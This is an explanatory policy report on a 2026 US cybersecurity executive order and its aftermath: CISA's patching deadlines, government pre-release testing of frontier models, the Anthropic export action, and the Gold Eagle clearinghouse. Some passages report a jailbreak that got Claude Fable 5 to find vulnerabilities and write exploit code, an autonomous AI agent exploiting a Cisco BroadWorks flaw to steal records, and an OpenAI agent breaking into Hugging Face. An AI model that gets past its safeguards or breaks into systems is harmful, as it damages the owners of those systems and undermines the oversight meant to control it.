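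According to FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that certifies cloud services for government use, agencies had until August 7 to update their policies and must start applying the full table on December 7, 2026. But CISA began using the shorter deadlines for new catalog entries almost immediately. The security newsletter ENKVA counted five entries between June 11 and June 16. Four concerned flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet without logging in, and each had a three-day deadline. The fifth concerned a flaw that required a login, and agencies had two weeks.

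### How much the order had to do with it

CISA's press release, which appears in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*, cites the order by name and repeats its phrase about expediting and prioritizing civilian cyber defense. The directive opens with CISA's powers under an existing statute, which would have allowed CISA to issue it without the order.

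Most of the work was probably done by June 2. Eight days is very little time to write a directive with 16 combinations of risk factors and separate implementation guidance, and Butera said the directive grew out of years of assessing and talking with agencies. CISA staff may have known about the order in advance, since a nearly identical draft existed in May. The order may have sped up the release, but it probably did not cause the change in policy.

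### Whether agencies can meet the deadlines

Butera said CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because it believed agencies could manage three. But the law firm Wiley Rein's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and pointed out that the three-day limit assumes a patch exists. It also noted that agencies may find it hard to verify whether an attack can be automated. AFCEA noted that agencies had to comply after severe cuts to their budgets and staff.

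Agencies' record on earlier directives supports the doubters. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reported in September that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found over 75% of civilian agencies had missed the deadline in a directive on cloud security. The inspector general also concluded that CISA cannot compel agencies to carry out its directives. The law requires agencies to comply, but CISA cannot punish one that does not. Changing cloud settings is different work from installing patches, so the 75% figure is only a rough guide to how agencies will do after December 7.

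CISA has also left a gap around operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as heating, pumps and power supplies. On October 6, after a summer of attacks on water utilities, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition asked CISA for a directive devoted to these systems. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reported that the coalition thought CISA lacked a complete picture of the equipment civilian agencies run. The coalition wanted each agency to name one official responsible for this equipment, because often neither the technology office nor the building managers take on the job. The coalition's members include security companies that could profit from new requirements, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found the month before that most civilian agencies had not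 carried out 2023 requirements for such devices.

### One listed flaw, an agency and a bank

Two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, provided a good test of the deadlines in October 2026. News of the flaws caused alarm on October 20, and the next day CISA urged everyone to patch. On the evening of Monday, October 26, it added both flaws to its catalog and ordered civilian agencies to fix them by Thursday, October 29 (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

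Nobody had confirmed a successful attack on a real target by then. CISA counts attempts as active exploitation, and security companies had reported thousands of failed ones. Greig also reported that it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP, which suggests that some agencies would spend much of the three days finding the affected machines.

If the Department of Education ran a public website on a vulnerable version of PHP, it would have to install the patch by Thursday. If it could not, CISA advised taking the site offline. Disconnecting a system can also change its deadline, because outsiders can no longer reach it. If CISA had judged that the flaws gave attackers total control, the department would also have to check whether someone had already broken in.

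The bank would face the same attackers, but Thursday's deadline would not legally bind it. CISA issues these directives under a law on the security of federal information systems, and only federal agencies must obey them. Adding a flaw to the catalog does not change that. CISA "strongly encourages" others to follow the directive, but the bank could decline. Bank regulators do expect a sound security program and could criticize a bank that left a well-known flaw open for months. That expectation comes from banking law, however, and does not make CISA's deadline binding on the bank.

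If the bank runs a computer system for an agency, however, the directive covers that system. The directive does not bind contractors directly, but it requires agencies to review their contracts and identify what needs changing. The bank's contract could then require it to meet the deadline for that one system.

The largest effect on private companies so far has come through this route. FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules compulsory for cloud providers in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA's directive, it moved the start date up to December 7, 2026, and the end of the grace period to March 7, 2027. After that, providers that do not follow the rules will lose their certification. Many of these companies sell similar services to private customers, who may also benefit.

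FedRAMP is also stricter than CISA in that its providers must assume an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. A case from November suggests this rule is sensible. On November 10 CISA listed a flaw in Cisco BroadWorks, a telephone system, and gave agencies 14 days to address it. The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had already used the flaw against a European telecom provider, in a campaign that took thousands of billing and device records.

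CISA's table gives agencies three days to fix a listed flaw if outsiders can reach it and attackers can automate the attack, no matter how little control the attack gives them. The 14-day deadline therefore suggests that CISA either did not consider this attack reliably automatable or assumed that agencies' systems were not exposed. One success by an AI agent does not prove that the attack works reliably. But as AI agents improve, attacks on more flaws will become automatable, and many of those flaws will move to shorter deadlines. Butera's 1% could then be much too low. CISA has committed to reassessing the timelines every fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov.

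### Tools for small hospitals, banks and utilities

The rest of Section 2(c) calls for guidance that would establish or expand federal programs for AI-enabled defensive tools and give state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure easier access to security tools. The order's examples are "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where appropriate, the tools may include covered frontier models, meaning AI models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set under Section 3.

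BOD 26-04 gives these organizations a method to copy but little else. CISA already offered some free services before the order, including regular scans of an organization's internet-facing systems for known flaws, and several thousand critical infrastructure organizations had signed up. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for expanded tools and services for states and local authorities.

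Access to a powerful model would probably be less useful to a rural hospital than to a software company. The hospital buys nearly all its software and cannot rewrite it, so if a model found a new flaw in a patient-records system, the hospital could do little more than report it to the vendor. A model that checked its network settings or sorted its backlog of patches could be more useful, if the hospital had someone to act on the results. Many small hospitals and utilities have no full-time security staff. Shared staff or a managed service might help them more, and 2(c) is worded broadly enough to allow either. Wide access also adds risk, since an attacker could steal any of the additional accounts.

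On July 15, the day after Gold Eagle launched, CISA and the NSA joined the national cybersecurity centers of the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, and Japan's computer emergency response center, in publishing guidance for software makers. Inside Privacy (2026) described it as best practices for companies that want to set up coordinated disclosure programs and work with outside researchers. It encourages them to have transparent processes for receiving, evaluating and fixing reported flaws. The guidance is voluntary, but it addresses a real weakness, because a researcher or AI company with a valid report often cannot find anyone at the vendor to take it. It also shows some cooperation with allies, which critics had found missing from the order, although joint advice on handling reports is much less than exchanging the reports themselves.

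### Grants and hiring

Section 2(e) gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the President, until July 2 to determine whether any existing grant programs had money that could go to applicants developing advanced AI vulnerability detection. OMB had to work with the National Cyber Director and CISA. The provision does not require anyone to award a grant, and OMB could have complied by concluding that no suitable money existed. The White House described the task more broadly, as identifying "funding opportunities".

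OMB's choices were limited because Congress sets the purposes of each grant program. Money for rural broadband, for example, cannot pay for a bug-finding model. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already funded such work through a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams had to build systems that could both find and patch flaws, and the winner received $4 million. A similar grant program, covering both finding and patching, would have suited the conditions of 2026 better than one for detection alone.

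Section 2(f) of the order gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, until August 1 to expand US Tech Force's "hiring and placement pathways" for information cybersecurity specialists, meaning the ways it recruits them and assigns them to agencies. OPM launched the program in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies, mostly early in their careers and for two-year terms.

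The order does not set a number of hires or add money for salaries. An expansion could still help agencies meet CISA's deadlines, since someone has to test and install each patch. But recruits on two-year terms will need time to learn an agency's systems, many of which are old and poorly documented, and may leave soon after. At best, they will partly replace the experienced staff agencies lost in the cuts.

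### Prosecution under existing law

Section 4 instructs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. It creates no new offense, which only Congress could do. The Federal Register text names three existing statutes, all in Title 18 of the US Code:

- Section 1028 punishes fraud involving identity documents and personal identifiers. It covers making or selling false documents, and using another person's identity to commit a crime.
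- Section 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorized access to computers in order to steal information or commit fraud. It also covers deliberate damage, trafficking in passwords, and extortion by threatening a computer or its data.
- Section 1343 punishes wire fraud, a scheme to obtain money or property by deception using electronic communications across state or national borders. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution.

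One scheme can violate all three statutes. If a thief used an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers, copied patients' personal details and applied for loans in their names, prosecutors could charge the break-in under Section 1030, the misuse of identities under Section 1028 and the false loan applications under Section 1343.

None of these statutes makes AI part of the offense, so prosecutors must prove the same things whether or not the defendant used a model. The effect of Section 4 is therefore difficult to measure, because an indictment for AI-assisted hacking would look much the same with or without the order, unless the Justice Department mentioned the order. Section 4 also has no deadline and does not require the Attorney General to count or report such cases.

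The main offenses require knowledge or intent, so the statutes apply more clearly when a person deliberately uses an AI agent to attack someone else's computer than when an agent breaks into a system its user never meant it to touch. The order does not address this problem, and it could not change the elements of a crime.

Section 4 could also worry honest researchers who use AI to look for flaws. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors should decline to bring Computer Fraud and Abuse Act charges for good-faith security research. The order does not mention or withdraw that policy.

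Many of the most capable attackers are probably beyond the reach of American prosecutors. Prosecutors can charge foreign hackers whose crimes affect computers in the United States, but they have to identify the hackers first. The Hacker News described the operator of the AI agent in the BroadWorks attack only as an unknown Chinese-speaking actor. A trial also usually requires a foreign government to arrest the suspect and hand them over.

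## June to August 2026: voluntary government testing of frontier models

Section 3 of the order covers AI models that an attacker might use, and asks developers to let the government test their most capable models before giving other outsiders access. Ten days after Trump signed the order, before officials had decided how the tests would run, the Commerce Department used a different law to make Anthropic restrict two of its models. The company took both offline. This made it hard for developers to treat the tests as purely voluntary.

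### How early access is meant to work

The secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security had until August 1 to produce a voluntary framework for developers and a classified benchmark, which is a set of tests for comparing models. The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", which presumably include finding unknown flaws and writing exploits for them. Section 3 does not require tests of other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons.

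Officials also had to set a threshold on the benchmark, and a model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The Federal Register text assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, but it probably also covers the decision on each model, since the order names nobody else to make it. Officials can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

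Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, aiming to promote innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A bank, a power company or the maker of an operating system would fit that aim, but the order doesn't define "trusted partners" or specify what happens if the developer and the government disagree about one.

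Suppose a company is building a model called Heron and plans to give it to trusted partners on October 1, 2026. In August it asks whether Heron is covered, and the NSA director decides that it is. The government's access could begin on September 1. During September, federal testers run Heron on the benchmark while the company and officials agree on a list of partners. The partners receive the model on October 1 and start using it to look for flaws in their own software. The company releases Heron to the public on November 12, 72 days after the government got access.

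The 30 days end with the partner release on October 1, not the public release on November 12. Press accounts often describe them as a review before public release, which is accurate only if the developer skips the partner stage. The order sets no minimum length for that stage, so the company could release Heron to partners and the public on the same day, leaving partners no head start. It could also give the government ten days instead of 30, or none.

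If the testers found that Heron could break into a bank's payment system, they could warn the company and ask it to wait, but Section 3 does not give them the power to block the release.

### What the no-licensing clause does

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a rule that developers must get a license, a permit or any other advance approval from the government before they build a new AI model or make it available to others.

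The clause prevents officials from citing Section 3 as authority to block a model, but they can still use any powers they have under other laws. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, expected courts to stop any attempt at a licensing system that lacked a plausible basis in statute, with or without the clause. In June the Commerce Department cited a statute, but lawyers disagreed about whether it applied.

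### The action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

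The letter did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the action to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. With certain prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

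Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that this was routine defensive work. In the company's tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in the outcome of these tests, but if the results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this particular capability from attackers.

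Anthropic received the letter even though it had already done much of what Section 3 asks for. In the weeks before the launch, it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to try to break Fable's safeguards.

#### The legal basis

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a license because an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce normally uses the regulation for named countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

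The harder legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user in Toronto who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown also pointed to a bill in Congress that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

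Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the best reply available to Commerce unconvincing. Commerce could argue that access transfers some of the technology, because foreign companies can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay objected that the export rules exclude compiled software from the same kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It called the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

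On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, while the case was still pending. The withdrawal left the legal theory behind them untested in court, and Commerce could try it again.

#### The reversal

The government lifted the export controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

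By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The company reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI center, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

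Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It would give the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and take part in the Section 2(d) clearinghouse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary security standard.

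The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described Commerce as dropping the license requirement in exchange for security commitments. Anthropic presented these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Either way, Anthropic promised early access of the kind described in Section 3 while the government controlled whether the company could sell its best model. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" is odd because the government had just disclaimed any preclearance of models.

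### Pressure on other developers

On June 24, while Fable was still offline, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others had done.

Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed it "at the request of the US government". OpenAI called the limit a short-term step while it helped the administration develop the order's framework. On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, in the words of an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

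This resembled the partner stage in Section 3 and came five weeks before the framework was due. It also went further, because the government appears to have decided when the stage ended. The order did not require OpenAI to agree, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and refusing would have been very risky.

The June events show that the government was willing to act against a released model on short notice and could obtain a delay from another company by asking. They are not evidence that Section 3 is itself compulsory, because Commerce acted under export law and the framework did not exist yet.

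### The framework after August 1

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework had been complete by the deadline. The threshold is classified, and the White House decided not to publish the framework even though it is unclassified. The official explained the decision by saying that the White House does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

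Officials showed it to invited companies the next day. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so most public knowledge of it comes from their memories. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on anonymous sources, reported these terms:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either phrase.
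- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside it.
- The government must store a model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and keep detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

The storage rules and logs address the order's call for protection against leaks and theft. The definition is much less useful, because a developer needs to know early whether its next model is covered, and what counts as "state-of-the-art" changes with every major release. One source told Axios in September that the government was basically saying "you know what I mean".

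Officials also encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models. Test results are more relevant at that stage because later training can change what a model can do, but companies have less time to fix problems before the planned launch.

The exclusion of open models may not last. Officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the testing to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. In one respect, testing matters more for these models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

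#### CAISI's uncertain role

Government testing predates the order. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. CPO Magazine reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI also had voluntary testing agreements with the center before June 2.

Section 3 gives NIST only a consulting role, through the Commerce Department, and leaves the main decision to the NSA. This may make sense for a classified test of hacking ability, which the NSA is well placed to judge. But CAISI already had agreements with companies and had just tested Fable's safeguards. Under the reported framework, several agencies review models, but it is not publicly clear how they divide the work or whether CAISI's older agreements continue alongside it.

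#### Evidence of use

The best-documented use of the process since August is the review of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model and stressed that this was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

Astra seems an obvious candidate for designation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyber ability. In tests by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its own safeguards.

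Altman did not disclose whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long the government had access to it, or whether the results led to any changes. The case therefore shows that a leading developer took part, but not whether the review made the release safer. The government does not appear to have publicly named any model as covered.

In early August, officials told companies to expect a public event promoting the framework later that month, according to Semafor. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it limits sharing those models with foreign governments. It does not appear to have been published since.

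### The arguments over early access

The main argument for early access is that defenders can repair their software before attackers get an equally capable model. Project Glasswing offers some evidence for this, particularly Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox. The Congressional Research Service thought a review before release could also give earlier warning of how a model might be abused. The James Madison Institute noted that companies could share models with CAISI a few weeks before release under existing arrangements, without any new legal authority.

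The partners do most of the repairs, and they start only after the government's 30-day review. If a developer has a fixed public release date, a longer federal review leaves its partners less time. Even a long partner stage would help companies that own their code much more than it would help overloaded volunteer maintainers.

The head start also disappears if someone else releases a comparable model. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Supporters can reasonably reply that a few weeks' warning about the strongest American models is still useful, though how useful depends on how far behind the open models are.

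#### Secrecy

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found the decision to withhold the framework baffling. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is too high, or whether officials apply it equally to favored and disfavored companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Some companies may also decline to take part because they don't know the terms.

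The test questions are best kept secret because published tests can end up in a model's training data, which makes its score meaningless, and could also show attackers what to attempt. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench, and the company built a private version from 20 newer vulnerabilities because of concerns that test material had appeared in the model's training data.

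This argument applies to the questions but not to the rules. OpenAI publishes the definition of its Critical level, which a model meets if, for example, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The government could publish a similar description of its threshold, along with the deadlines, the storage rules and the method for choosing partners, and it has not explained why it won't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly called for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

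#### Too weak, or too close to licensing

Some critics think voluntary terms are too weak, since a developer can stay out, hand over a model late or release it despite a bad result. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined, if officials defined covered models narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that the framework was a rulebook for protecting the public and not "a handshake deal with tech companies", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. The gap had become more visible after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

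The administration's best reply is that the leading American developers have cooperated, so a mandate would add little in their case. The administration also could not impose a general testing requirement without an act of Congress. But today's leaders may stop cooperating if a review ever blocks an important launch.

Others fear that the scheme is already a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it on June 26 as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, made a similar complaint in August. So did the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which worried that a President could reward friends and punish enemies by controlling who gets a model and when. It noted that the administration had been fighting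 Anthropic in court since early 2026 over a separate military dispute.

Defenders of the scheme can cite Section 3(c), the withdrawal of the controls after 18 days and Altman's description of the Astra review as a "productive process". They can also argue that any government would want a way to stop a truly dangerous release. The Center for American Progress accepted this point and conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

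The licensing critics have the stronger argument about June, because the government decided in practice when two companies could offer their best models to the public. Their argument is weaker for the period since August. The public account of Astra's release contains no sign that officials delayed it, although the secrecy would make a private request for delay hard to detect.

Several critics want Congress to legislate. The Center for American Progress proposed a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. In its June 12 protest, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

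## July and August 2026: the launch of Gold Eagle and how it handles a report

The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, 42 days after Trump signed the order and 12 days after the deadline in Section 2(d). Treasury Secretary Bessent may still have met the deadline, because the order required him only to form the clearinghouse by July 2, not to announce it. Officials said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already receiving vulnerability reports, but they did not say when it had started.

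### The announcement

The White House (2026) press release named four government participants: the White House, the Treasury, the Department of War, and the Department of Homeland Security through CISA. It did not list the NSA, although the order had told Bessent to consult the Secretary of War through the NSA's director. It credited unnamed open-source groups and critical infrastructure companies with building the system, using "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which is consistent with the order providing no new money.

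National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and an unnamed senior official gave more detail on a press call the same day. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Treasury houses Gold Eagle with support from the other agencies. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* also put the Treasury in charge. In September the law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), listed the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers. These accounts can all be true if the Treasury is formally in charge but shares the work. CISA probably does more of that work than the launch suggested, since it sponsors VINCE, the reporting platform Gold Eagle relies on, and published most of the operating details. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative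 for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* noted after the launch that the White House had not specified who would run the clearinghouse day to day.

Officials described some functions as already working and others as plans. According to the White House, Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritize vulnerabilities and to "coordinate scanning verifications", which could mean either checking what scans have found or checking who is scanning what. The senior official said the clearinghouse was also validating vulnerabilities, and engineers from government and industry were working to triage and fix them. Staff were still building a system to pass vulnerabilities to the organizations concerned without leaking them. Gold Eagle also planned to look for new flaws with closed AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Mythos 5 only two weeks earlier.

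The administration published no figures for reports received, flaws confirmed or patches completed, so the announcement does not show how much work the clearinghouse had done. It also did not name the participating companies. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the missing names included the AI firms, although Anthropic had already promised to take part. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) still did not know which private companies were involved when they wrote *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, a July 22 note for clients of the law firm Paul Hastings. A week later, another law firm, K&L Gates, in its alert *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), found no government guidance on how a company could join.

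Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 sharing law, which protects companies that share cyber threat information and was due to expire at the end of September. The senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

### CISA's narrower description

At the launch, the White House called Gold Eagle "a new operational model for cyber defense". In a fact sheet on August 14, CISA described it much more narrowly, as "a software capability" that takes in AI-enabled vulnerability reports, validates them and merges those that describe the same flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

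*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) summarized the rest of the fact sheet. Gold Eagle helps initially sort incoming reports and reduce duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, which remains CISA's main tool for that work. CISA presented Gold Eagle as an extra reporting channel that supplements what companies and open-source communities already do. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quoted the agency's promise to create "new tooling that supports the core VINCE platform".

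The White House uses the name "Gold Eagle" for the whole clearinghouse, including the agencies and companies that take part, while CISA mostly uses it for the software that handles reports before they become cases.

CISA also told people making a traditional vulnerability disclosure to "continue to use VINCE" rather than Gold Eagle, according to Wiley Rein. A company under attack should report the incident through the existing channels, since Gold Eagle deals with flaws and not with break-ins.

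### VINCE, VINTS and VINCE-NT

After the press call, The Record and CyberScoop printed the platform's name as VINTS, while Cybersecurity Dive printed VINCE. VINCE is correct. The platform's welcome page, CERT/CC's *VINCE*, gives the full name as the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, from the same month as the launch, also uses VINCE. Reporters probably misheard the name on the call, since "Vince" and "vints" sound almost the same.

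CyberScoop also described the platform as new, but VINCE dates from 2020. The new part is probably the intake software that CISA described in August. The Record's account of the call supports this, because Cairncross distinguished VINCE, the hub for coordination, from a platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped to build for the clearinghouse's "intake portion".

CISA has since introduced a real platform with a similar name, VINCE-NT, short for "New Technology". It launched on September 17, 2026, and CISA hosts it itself instead of relying on Carnegie Mellon, according to French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, reported that it gives CISA's staff better tools for ranking reports and automates part of publishing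 advisories. CISA planned to move active cases to it over the following weeks and leave inactive ones on the old platform.

Since November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT, according to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. People can still use the old VINCE to reach CERT/CC. The notice does not mention Gold Eagle, so it is unclear which platform now holds the clearinghouse's cases. If those cases count as CISA's, they should have moved to VINCE-NT, and CISA's case managers may now do some of the work that the August accounts attributed to CERT/CC.

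### From report to public notice

No public document describes the whole path of a report. The table below shows the process as of August, based on CISA's fact sheet, a statement from the Software Engineering Institute and CERT/CC's older procedures. The order of the automated steps is a guess.

| Step | Who acts | Role of AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Anyone with a finding | The reporter may have used it to find the flaw | Documented, except for how to use the extra channel |
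| Automated sorting | Gold Eagle and VINCE software | Yes | Institute's statement, in the future tense |
| Deduplication | Gold Eagle software | Likely | CISA names the function but not the method |
| Validation | Gold Eagle, perhaps with human reviewers | Likely | CISA names the function but not the method |
| Ranking | VINCE software | Yes | Institute's statement; no published criteria |
| Handover | CERT/CC analysts | None documented | Institute's statement |
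| Contact with vendor or maintainer | CERT/CC analysts | None documented | Inferred from CERT/CC's usual practice |
| Patch | Vendor or maintainer, perhaps with help | The developer's choice | Usual practice, plus one official's remark |
| Public notice | CERT/CC and the vendor | None documented | Inferred from CERT/CC's usual practice |

#### Sending a report

On CERT/CC's form, the reporter names the product and version, describes the flaw, and explains what an attacker would need beforehand and gain afterwards. CERT/CC prefers reports with a proof of concept, a short demonstration that the flaw is real. The form also has a question about tools and techniques, where a company could mention an AI scan. Reporters may use a pseudonym and ask CERT/CC to keep their contact details from the vendor. They can file without an account, but CERT/CC's *For Reporters* warns that they then cannot take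 part in the case.

This form suits a person with one finding. It takes a single attachment of up to 10 MB and allows several flaws in one submission only if they affect the same product. A company whose AI model found flaws in 200 products would have to fill it in 200 times. Gold Eagle's extra channel presumably avoids this by accepting reports in bulk, but the published summaries of the fact sheet do not explain how to use it. A machine-readable format would help. For flaws in AI systems, Carnegie Mellon researchers have worked on FLARE-AI, a website that turns a completed form into a standardized, machine-readable report and can send it to the institute.

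It is also hard to tell which reports belong in the new channel. "AI-enabled" could describe a flaw that a model found by itself or one that a researcher found with some help from a model. By the summer of 2026, the second meaning must have covered a large share of serious security research.

#### Sorting, merging and checking

The best evidence that AI handles reports inside the clearinghouse comes from Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute. He told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in very large numbers of reports and "use automation and AI to analyze and prioritize" them before delivering them to CERT/CC. He did not name a model. CISA says Gold Eagle does the early sorting, while Ruggiero says VINCE does, but both describe software sorting reports before the formal disclosure process begins.

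People did this sorting before Gold Eagle. In May, *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) described the routine of the Idaho National Laboratory team that supports CISA's disclosure work. The team collects reports, checks whether each flaw already has a CVE identifier, and searches old cases and publications before opening a case.

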